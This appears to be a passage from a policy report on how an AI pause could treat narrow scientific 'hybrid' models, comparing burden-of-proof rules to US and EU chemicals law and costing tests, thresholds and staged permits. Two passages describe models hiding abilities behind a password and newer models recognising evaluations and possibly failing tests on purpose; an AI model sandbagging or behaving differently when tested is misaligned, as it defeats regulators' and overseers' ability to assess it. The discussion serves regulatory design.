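EPA estimates that its work on new and existing chemicals costs $146.8 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026). In 2024 the agency raised its fee for a new-chemical notice from $16,000 to $37,000, with a large discount for small firms. Fees are meant to cover a quarter of the cost, but EPA collected no more than $5.5 million in five of the six years from 2019 to 2024, so taxpayers paid for nearly all of the work in those years.

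Companies also file fewer notices for new chemicals. In 2009 Stephenson put the number of new chemicals at about 700 a year, and in fiscal year 2024 EPA received 192 notices. The two figures may not count exactly the same thing, and the decline has other possible causes, but EPA accepts that higher fees tend to go with fewer notices. Some of the chemicals that companies never submitted were probably safe and useful, though there is no way to tell which.

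EPA still has to prove that a chemical already on sale poses a risk, and this year it lost another big case. The case concerned methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers and other products. In 2020, EPA found that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of its 53 uses. In 2024, EPA issued a rule that banned 40 uses and put strict controls on the other 13. On 15 September 2026, a federal appeals court threw out both the rule and the risk finding behind it (Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The judges held that EPA had to show an unreasonable risk for each use separately, and that it had no good evidence for assuming that workers wore no protective equipment (Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

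A regulator under an exempt-first pause could face both objections. It would have to defend its assumptions about what users would do with a model, such as whether they would train it further. A demand for proof for each use would be even harder to meet. EPA could list the 53 uses of methylene chloride, but nobody can list what a general model might do, which is largely why such models worry people.

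In May 2026, by contrast, a different appeals court faulted EPA for *not* restricting some sources of decaBDE, a flame retardant that persists in the environment. Beveridge & Diamond explain that Congress had written a stricter provision for persistent chemicals, and the court found no substantial evidence to justify leaving those sources unrestricted. So the same agency may have to prove danger for one chemical and justify inaction for another, depending on the legal presumption for each.

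The argument over the burden of proof continues. Committees in both houses of Congress have drafted changes to the act, and in August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it (SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026)).

### Europe's rule of "no data, no market"

The European Union made companies responsible for providing data on the chemicals they sell through REACH, a regulation that took effect in June 2007 and was phased in over 11 years. Its Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance each year has to register it, with information about its properties and hazards, before selling it. Larger volumes require more tests.

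By the final deadline for existing substances, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000. That is about a hundred times the number EPA had forced companies to test in three decades. The comparison somewhat overstates Europe's advantage, because a company can often register a substance using old studies or data from a similar one. The European Chemicals Agency has also found important gaps in many of the files it has examined closely.

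REACH is only partly restrict-first. A company can start production three weeks after it files unless the agency objects, and the agency first checks only that the file is complete. If the authorities want to restrict a substance later, they generally have to show an unacceptable risk. Companies face the heaviest burden for the substances of greatest concern, once the EU has put them on a special list. As Stephenson explains, a company that wants to keep using one needs authorisation. It must show that it can control the risks adequately, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists.

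| | Who supplies the data? | Who loses if they are indecisive? | What does silence mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US new chemicals, 1976–2016 | The company, but only what it already has | Usually the regulator | The company can start after 90 days |
| US new chemicals since 2016 | The company, and EPA can require more | The company, which gets restrictions | The company waits |
| US existing chemicals | Mostly the regulator | The regulator | Sales continue |
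| REACH registration | The company | The company if required data are missing, otherwise the regulator | The company can start after three weeks |

REACH shows that a regulator can get data from companies without making each of them wait for a decision. A similar rule for hybrids could require a full set of test results but let a company proceed if the regulator doesn't object. This would avoid the American queue, but officials might not read a bad result in time, and a well-equipped company can train quite a large model in three weeks.

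### What could a laboratory offer as evidence?

To show that its hybrid is narrow, the laboratory could point to the model's purpose, data, scores on general tests, and behavior after a little more training. These roughly match the four meanings of "narrow", and some can prove much more than others.

Purpose is the easiest thing to document. The laboratory's grant application, contracts and staff list would support its claim to be working on enzymes, and inspectors could look for inconsistencies among them. These checks might expose a company that was lying about its plans, but they wouldn't help anyone predict what an honest laboratory's model will be able to do.

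Inspectors can check the data more rigorously if the laboratory saves copies of the model during training. An inspector can take one copy, repeat the next stretch of training on the declared data, and see whether the result closely matches the next copy. Repeating 1 per cent of the laboratory's run would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent of their rated speed. A laboratory that had secretly added a few billion tokens of computer code would risk being caught. But even perfectly verified protein data don't make the model narrow if it could already write essays before training on them.

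Some developers would object to showing their data at all. A drug company's molecules may be its most valuable secret. Under the American chemicals act, about 95 per cent of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential, according to Stephenson. The supervised access that Scher and colleagues propose includes a log of who looked at what and protections against copying, which seems a reasonable compromise if companies trust the staff.

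Tests of general ability are more direct, but their scores have to be compared with something. A regulator could give the same unfamiliar tasks in programming, law and planning to the hybrid and to ordinary language models trained with about as much compute. If the hybrid did about as well as the ordinary models, it would be general. If it did little better than guessing on tasks they did well, its compute had probably gone into something else.

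The comparison depends on whether the training that the hybrid inherited from its original chat model counts. The compute in the laboratory's new run could train an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters on about 2.3 trillion tokens. The hybrid would easily beat that model because of its earlier training, so it is fairer to compare the hybrid with the original chat model.

For example, Calpha kept about 89 per cent of its starting model's advantage over guessing on MMLU-Pro, which is too much to count as narrow under any sensible pass mark. But the test had only 350 questions, so Calpha's score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 8,000 questions. That precision matters if the rule depends on whether training made a model slightly better or slightly worse.

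The last kind of evidence comes from training the finished model a little more on general examples to see whether general skills come back. A regulator would need a control for this too, such as a model of the same size that had never learnt much English. If the hybrid improved far more than the control from the same examples, it must already have had the skills in some form. Training the laboratory's model on 100 million tokens for this test would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the original run. Renting the chips would cost roughly $100, though the staff to design the test would cost far more.

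Some evidence suggests the skills could come back. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to hide certain abilities unless the user gave a password. Training the models on a few good examples was often enough to restore the abilities without the password. This result may not carry over to a hybrid trained only on proteins, which might lose the skills rather than hide them. But it does mean that a regulator shouldn't rely on poor scores on general tests alone, because a developer could produce them on purpose and they would look the same as an honest laboratory's.

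### Why failures prove less than successes

Success at several unrelated tasks can show that a model is general. If the enzyme model repairs unfamiliar software, drafts a contract and plans a conference, it is general, even if it then fails at chess. The regulator should check that the answers weren't in the training data. No list of failures can show as conclusively that the model is narrow, because it might succeed at the next task, or at the same one with clearer instructions.

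Statistics can narrow the gap a little. Suppose that a regulator picks 300 tasks at random from a large collection and the model fails them all. A model that could do 1 per cent of the collection would fail all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the regulator can be fairly confident that the model can do less than 1 per cent of those tasks. But in a collection of 10,000, the model might still be able to do nearly 100, and the calculation doesn't cover tasks that nobody thought to include.

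Taken literally, a restrict-first default requires the laboratory to prove something that no amount of testing can establish. Chemicals regulators face a similar difficulty, since no finite set of studies can show that a substance will never hurt anyone. REACH avoids this by listing the information required at each production volume. A pause could likewise define a narrow model as one that scores below set thresholds on specified kinds of test, both before and after a fixed amount of further training. A laboratory could prove that its model meets this definition. Some models would meet it and still be general in ways the tests missed, and developers would learn to design models around the listed tests, so the regulator would have to keep some of the questions secret and change them often.

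A regulator can learn even less from a model's failures if the model can recognise a test. In autumn 2026, both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer models showed more signs of recognising when they were being evaluated. Such a model could behave differently in ordinary use, and might even do badly on tests on purpose. This is probably a minor concern for a small protein model built on last year's open software, but it is a serious one for a hybrid built on the most capable models, where a wrongful exemption would also do the most harm. Further training offers some protection because it pushes the model towards its best answers, but nobody can be sure it works on a model that is failing deliberately.

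### What is a pass worth?

Suppose that 1,000 hybrids come before the regulator and 300 are general. A good test catches 90 per cent of the general models and clears 80 per cent of the narrow ones. It therefore misses 30 general models and clears 560 narrow ones. Among the 590 that pass,

30 / (30 + 560) ≈ 5 per cent

are general. If the test catches only 60 per cent of the general models, perhaps because some of them hide their abilities, it misses 120:

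120 / (120 + 560) ≈ 18 per cent

| Test catches | Chance that a model is general after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent of general models | 5 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 60 per cent of general models | 18 per cent | 56 per cent |

The earlier cut-offs were 20 per cent for a regulator who thinks a wrongful exemption is four times as bad as a wrongful restriction, and 2 per cent for one who thinks it is fifty times as bad. Before any test, each model has a 30 per cent chance of being general, so both regulators would refuse to exempt it. A pass on either test would satisfy the first regulator, though only just on the weaker one. The second would need a stronger test than either, one that missed no more than 11 of the 300 general models.

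A second test could help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, fewer than 1 per cent of the models that passed both would be general. But 252 of the 700 narrow models would fail at least one. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a model that hid its abilities from one test might hide them from the other.

The stricter regulator may be asking for too much, because those cut-offs apply to the chance that a model is *dangerously* general. If only a quarter of the general models that pass the good test are dangerous, a model that passes has about a 1.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, and both regulators should permit the training. This assumes that dangerous models are no better at passing than other general models, which is doubtful if any of them can tell when they are being tested.

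A pass would also be more reassuring if relabelling were rarer. If only 100 of the 1,000 hybrids were general, a hybrid that passed the good test would have a 1.4 per cent chance of being general, which is low enough for either regulator.

Under an exempt-first rule, the regulator might be allowed to block a model only if it is 90 per cent sure that the model is general. A model that fails the good test has a 66 per cent chance of being general, so its developer could still go ahead. To block it, the regulator would need a test that wrongly flagged no more than 30 of the 700 narrow models, instead of 140. An exempt-first rule therefore mainly requires a test that wrongly flags few narrow models, while a restrict-first rule mainly requires one that misses few general models.

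### The evidence comes too late

These calculations treat the hybrids as if they already existed, but the laboratory has to apply before it has a finished model to test.

Chemicals law stops being a good guide here. A chemist can make a few grams of a new solvent, test them on cells or animals, and learn something that will still be true when the solvent is made by the tonne. The European rule of "no data, no market" works because companies can collect the data before they sell the chemical. But a small trial of a hybrid may not show what the full-sized model could do. If a pause adopted a rule of "no data, no training", the laboratory could get the missing data only by doing the training it needed permission for.

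When a new chemical arrives without test data, EPA partly compensates by predicting its effects from tested substances with a similar structure, as Stephenson describes. A pause authority could similarly predict a new hybrid's effects from the starting model's scores, a small trial and the record of earlier hybrids. But EPA has tens of thousands of chemicals to draw on, while a pause authority would begin with a few dozen hybrids at most, built in quite different ways.

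A forecast like this would probably perform more like the weaker test than the good one. If it caught 60 per cent of general models, a regulator with a 20 per cent cut-off could barely approve the laboratory's run, and one with a 2 per cent cut-off would refuse it whatever the forecast showed. The regulator could instead let the laboratory train in a monitored data centre and ask for proof before anyone took the model out. The laboratory could then test the model itself, but if the model failed, the regulator would already have let the laboratory build it during the pause.

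## Could the default vary with the model or the size of the run?

Both defaults treat every doubtful hybrid alike, whether training takes a week on sixteen chips or months in a large data centre. Drafters could instead vary the default with the size of the run or how the laboratory builds the model. They could also let training start but keep checking it, or confine it to one place. People have proposed parts of all these designs, but mostly for AI in general.

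### Exempting small runs

The exempt-first default could apply to runs below a set size and the restrict-first default to runs above it. In practice, developers would decide about small runs, and the authority would decide about large ones.

Scher and colleagues come close to this by leaving runs below 10²² FLOP alone, but they propose no test of whether a model is narrow above that threshold. A much lower threshold would be hard to police because the draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Those chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

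The expected-loss formula gives another reason to vary the default. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a wrongful exemption is half as bad as a wrongful restriction at 10²² FLOP, and that this ratio grows in proportion to compute. The regulator should then refuse a run of 10²² FLOP only if the model is more than 67 per cent likely to be dangerous. The cut-off falls to 17 per cent at 10²³ FLOP and 2 per cent at 10²⁴ FLOP. If larger models also do more valuable science, the cut-off should fall more slowly.

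A small run on a secret and very capable model could do much more harm than the same run on Qwen3. Drafters could therefore limit the exemption to hybrids that start from public models or are trained from scratch.

Developers would also plan their runs to stay just under the size limit. For example, a developer could have trained only the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SciReasoner, which used about a fifth of the compute of the 8-billion version. But Wang and colleagues found that the larger version was consistently better at predicting molecular properties, and that the smaller one did worst on molecules that mix unusually well or badly with water. A developer could also split a project into smaller runs. Tang and colleagues trained specialist models in separate fields during post-training, then combined their abilities in one model. If each specialist counted as its own run, a large project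 could be treated as several small ones.

### Leaving the language model unchanged

Suppose a laboratory takes a finished chat model, keeps all its parameters unchanged, and trains only a new part that turns the model's internal values into protein structures. The chat model writes code no better than before. A pause could permit this kind of training and restrict any hybrid training that alters the language model. Inspectors can verify that the language model is unchanged by comparing its parameters before and after training.

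Nobody appears to have proposed this rule. The closest proposal is the lower ceiling that Scher and colleagues set for further training of older models.

The difficulty is in saying what "unchanged" means. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, kept every parameter of the chat model Qwen3-8B fixed and still taught it to fold proteins and explain what they do. They did this with adapters, which are small tables of extra numbers beside the model's own. Where the original model multiplies an input *x* by a table *W*, the adapted model computes

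*Wx* + *BAx* = (*W* + *BA*)*x*

Training changes only *A* and *B*, but the effect is the same as changing *W*. Anyone can add *BA* to *W* and get an ordinary chat model with new parameters. RumiFold has about 700 million adapter parameters, nearly a tenth as many as Qwen3-8B. A company could train similar adapters on computer code and truthfully say that it hadn't changed the original parameters.

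The rule would therefore have to cover anything that affects the model's replies. An inspector could put the same ordinary questions to the original and finished models, with randomness turned off, and require identical answers. RumiFold would probably fail, because the adapters that help it fold also operate when it answers questions. Lu and colleagues tried to keep it close to the original by mixing in conversations with Qwen's own answers, from a collection of 823,000, and penalising the model for departing from Qwen's predictions. A looser rule could allow small departures, but a model might stay close to the original in everyday conversation and still change in ways inspectors did not think to check.

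The rule also needs to limit the new part, or a company could attach a second language model and call it a scientific module. Allowing the part to output only data such as atomic coordinates would prevent that.

A strict version would hold back some science. RumiFold predicts protein structures better than Calpha, scoring 0.840 against 0.808 on one set of proteins and 0.714 against 0.635 on the CASP16 domains. Calpha would not qualify either, because Liu and colleagues retrained the whole chat model before freezing it. A predictor attached to a chat model with no protein training would probably do worse than both.

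Learning to fold proteins also seems to help with other tasks. When Lu and colleagues tested how well models predict what proteins do, RumiFold scored 0.683, compared with 0.638 for a similar model that had not learnt to fold and 0.666 for a published specialist model. On proteins less similar to the training data, however, RumiFold did no better than the specialist model (0.508 against 0.511).

### Giving permission in stages

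The authority could let the laboratory start training without promising that it may finish. The laboratory would stop at set checkpoints and hand over a copy of the model for outside assessors to test. Training could continue only if the model was no better at general tasks than the model the laboratory started with. The permission would expire on a fixed date unless the authority renewed it.

Several proposals contain a piece of this design, but nobody appears to have put the pieces together for scientific models:

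- Scher and colleagues would let their technical body demand copies during training and order a halt, but their approvals have no expiry date.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests approval before training and another check before release.
- Weil and colleagues include temporary exemptions among the options for lawmakers.
- Lifland and colleagues would eventually have assessors judge each company's risk, with an illustrative ceiling of 1 per cent existential risk a month. That adds up to about 11 per cent a year, far more than a protein model is likely to contribute, so almost any hybrid would pass.

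Lifland and colleagues concede that their option is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" because risk assessment is subjective. Staged permission for hybrids would have the same weakness wherever assessors had to use judgement.

Some developers already train in stages with tests in between. RumiFold started learning to answer questions about structure once its folding was accurate enough, and moved on to protein function after improving further. A regulator could put its own checks at the same points. But the folding stage ended after about a tenth of the 95,000 training updates, before the model had learnt to discuss proteins. Stopping then would have wasted little training, but a regulator would have learnt little about the finished model from a test at that point.

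A company with a relabelled project could exploit this by training on the protein data first and leaving the general data until after the last checkpoint. The permit would need to specify the order of the data as well as the amount.

### Using one shared facility

A pause could allow hybrid training only in a supervised public facility. Its staff would check the data, run the training and keep the finished model. Outside scientists would send in requests and get back sequences or structures. The governing body would decide which projects to accept. Only developers that wanted to take a model out of the facility would have to prove that it was narrow.

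A public facility reserved for scientific hybrids is also this report's own construction, because existing proposals for shared projects have other aims. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty and economies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would put frontier training in a joint project between the United States and its allies. Scher and colleagues would gather large clusters of chips in monitored buildings, but private companies could still own them.

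Such a facility would not need an enormous amount of compute. With 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, it could complete the enzyme laboratory's original run in about three hours, and repeat the main training of Calpha, SciReasoner, Intern-S1-Pro, ESM3 and Evo 2 in about 12 days altogether. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million.

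Getting people to use and trust the facility would be harder. A drug company might not hand over its molecules. The facility would also bring together chips, skilled staff and the best scientific models, so a government that wanted a general model would have most of what it needed in one building. Much would depend on who chose the projects and who could veto them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures. A treaty that promised a shared facility without setting out how decisions would be made would be open to the same objection.

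### Three models under six rules

Three cases show where the rules differ. The science model resembles SciReasoner, whose developers changed all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter chat model in a training run of about 10²² FLOP. The structure predictor uses an unaltered chat model. The trillion-parameter model resembles Intern-S1-Pro, whose training run was far larger.

The table assumes that the line for small runs is 10²² FLOP, that either side needs strong evidence to overturn a default, and that the regulator judges the whole system, including any chat model inside it.

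| Rule | Science model, 8 billion parameters | Structure predictor on an unchanged chat model | Trillion-parameter "scientific" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict-first | Blocked: developer must show it is narrow | Blocked: developer must show it is narrow, but it can still chat | Blocked: developer must show it is narrow |
| Exempt-first | Allowed: regulator must show it is general and probably can't before training | Blocked: regulator can easily show that the chat model is general | Blocked: regulator can use its predecessor's scores |
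| Small runs exempt | Allowed just below the line, with the burden on the regulator; blocked just above it, with the burden on the developer | Allowed: regulator must show it is general and that the exemption shouldn't apply | Blocked: developer must show it is narrow |
| Language model unchanged | Blocked: developer must show it is narrow | Allowed once the developer shows that the chat model is the same | Blocked: developer must show it is narrow |
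| Permission in stages | Starts: developer must pass each test | Starts and should pass: developer must show that general ability has not risen | Starts, then stops if general scores rise: developer must pass each test |
| Shared facility | Trains inside: developer must show it is narrow before taking it out | Trains inside: developer would struggle to take out the whole system | Trains inside only if the governing body agrees: developer could probably never take it out |

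The structure predictor fares worst under the two plain defaults, although it adds no general ability. Both rules depend on whether the finished system is general, and this one is because it started from a general chat model. To exempt it under the small-run rule as well, drafters would have to state that a general starting model doesn't by itself rule out the exemption. Otherwise the regulator could meet its burden just as easily as under the exempt-first default.

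The trillion-parameter model is easier to judge. *Intern-S1-Pro* places it in the "top tier of open-source models for general capabilities", so a regulator could start with the developers' description. Developers would presumably stop writing such descriptions once a pause began, but the test scores would still be available.

The rules differ most in how they treat the science model. It is small and useful, but its training alters a general model, and nobody knows beforehand how much general ability will remain. A drafter who cares mainly about small scientific projects would prefer the size rule or staged permission. A drafter who fears hidden improvements to language models would require an unchanged chat model, even if that meant losing some of those projects.

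### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. At the estimated rate of improvement, threefold a year, a limit of 10²² FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁰ after three years to keep more capable models from becoming exempt. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about six and a half hours.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a seventh of what it had been. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

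A limit can also become too strict. Weil and colleagues note that experience may show that some large models are low-risk, while better methods may make smaller ones more dangerous. A pause could then block harmless protein models above the limit while exempting capable chat models below it.

Even an exemption for one model can go out of date. Caputo worried about reasoning at the time of use, and Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at an important task. A hybrid that failed every general test in its first year might pass some in its third without any new training. Its developer could test it again, but by then other people might have copies.

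Supporters of thresholds reply that the law can require regular updates. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body could test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise those limits. Its director-general could make an urgent change immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. The draft also requires a full review every three years. At the estimated rate, the compute needed would fall 27-fold in that time, and Scher and colleagues accept that reviews may need to be more frequent.

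Lifland and colleagues would adjust their limits on companies' compute using a combined measure of AI abilities, ideally including some private tests that companies can't prepare for. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes keeping permitted AI at least two or three years away from gravely dangerous AI. If a leaked method shortened that time, the authority might order developers to destroy models that had been legal. A small enzyme model would rarely make much difference to the time remaining, but its developer would still want that written into the treaty.

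The size limit could fall automatically by 24 per cent every three months, which would cut it by two-thirds in a year. The authority could keep it higher only by publishing evidence that progress had slowed. A planned run of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP would be below the limit in January but above it in April, so it would be fair to apply the limit in force when the laboratory registered its plan.

A compute limit that falls over time would not necessarily harm science, because more efficient training would also let the laboratory build an equally good enzyme model with less compute. But the laboratory would be worse off if training methods improved faster for ordinary text than for proteins.

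Weil and colleagues warn that legislators tend not to include ways to update a law. The final version of SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, allowed only for an inflation adjustment. Weil and colleagues recommend predictable reviews by a competent body, and a clause stating the law's purpose so that officials can't stretch the law to cover something quite different. For a pause, that clause could state whether the aim is to stop all general models or only better ones.

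### Who could afford to apply?

More complicated rules favour applicants who can pay for advice. Suppose a staged permit has three checkpoints, each costing $50,000 in staff time and tests. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, which would cost $8,400 at $3 an hour. The $150,000 permit would cost about 18 times as much as the computing. For a run the size of Intern-S1-Pro's, the permit would cost less than a quarter as much as the computing.

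Exempting small runs avoids most of this problem. For AI regulation in general, Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating large developers instead of particular models. Under a pause, that might exempt a university laboratory altogether. But according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), a Californian expert report cautioned against thresholds based on features such as a developer's number of employees, because they may miss important developers. A large company could also pay a small one to do its training.

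Published decisions would help laboratories above the threshold. If the authority explained why it had allowed one enzyme model built on Qwen3, the next laboratory could copy the design and much of the application. The authority could describe the starting model, the amount and type of data, and the test results without revealing any secret molecules. Published decisions would help less with unusual designs, and the first applicant would still have to do the work that later applicants could reuse.

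### Stopping a project that is nearly finished

Staged permission becomes harder to withdraw as the developer spends more money. Political pressure is part of the reason, but the costs and benefits change too. Suppose that a project costs $10 million, that its science is worth $15 million, and that a dangerous model would do $100 million of harm. If *r* is the remaining cost in millions and *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, continuing is worthwhile when

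15 − *r* > 100*p*

At the start, *r* is 10, so the regulator should refuse if *p* is above 5 per cent. After the developer has spent $9 million, *r* is 1 and the cut-off rises to 14 per cent. By this calculation, the regulator should not let a developer start a model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, but should let the developer finish it if that risk is discovered near the end. Developers who understood this would have a reason to spend quickly and reveal problems late.

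The authority could write the original 5 per cent cut-off into the permit and apply it at every checkpoint. It would then sometimes stop a project that was worth finishing, but developers would gain nothing by rushing past the early tests. Automatic expiry would also help, because training would stop unless officials extended the permit. If the authority had to publish its reasons for each extension, it would find it harder to make an exception for a company that had already spent a lot.
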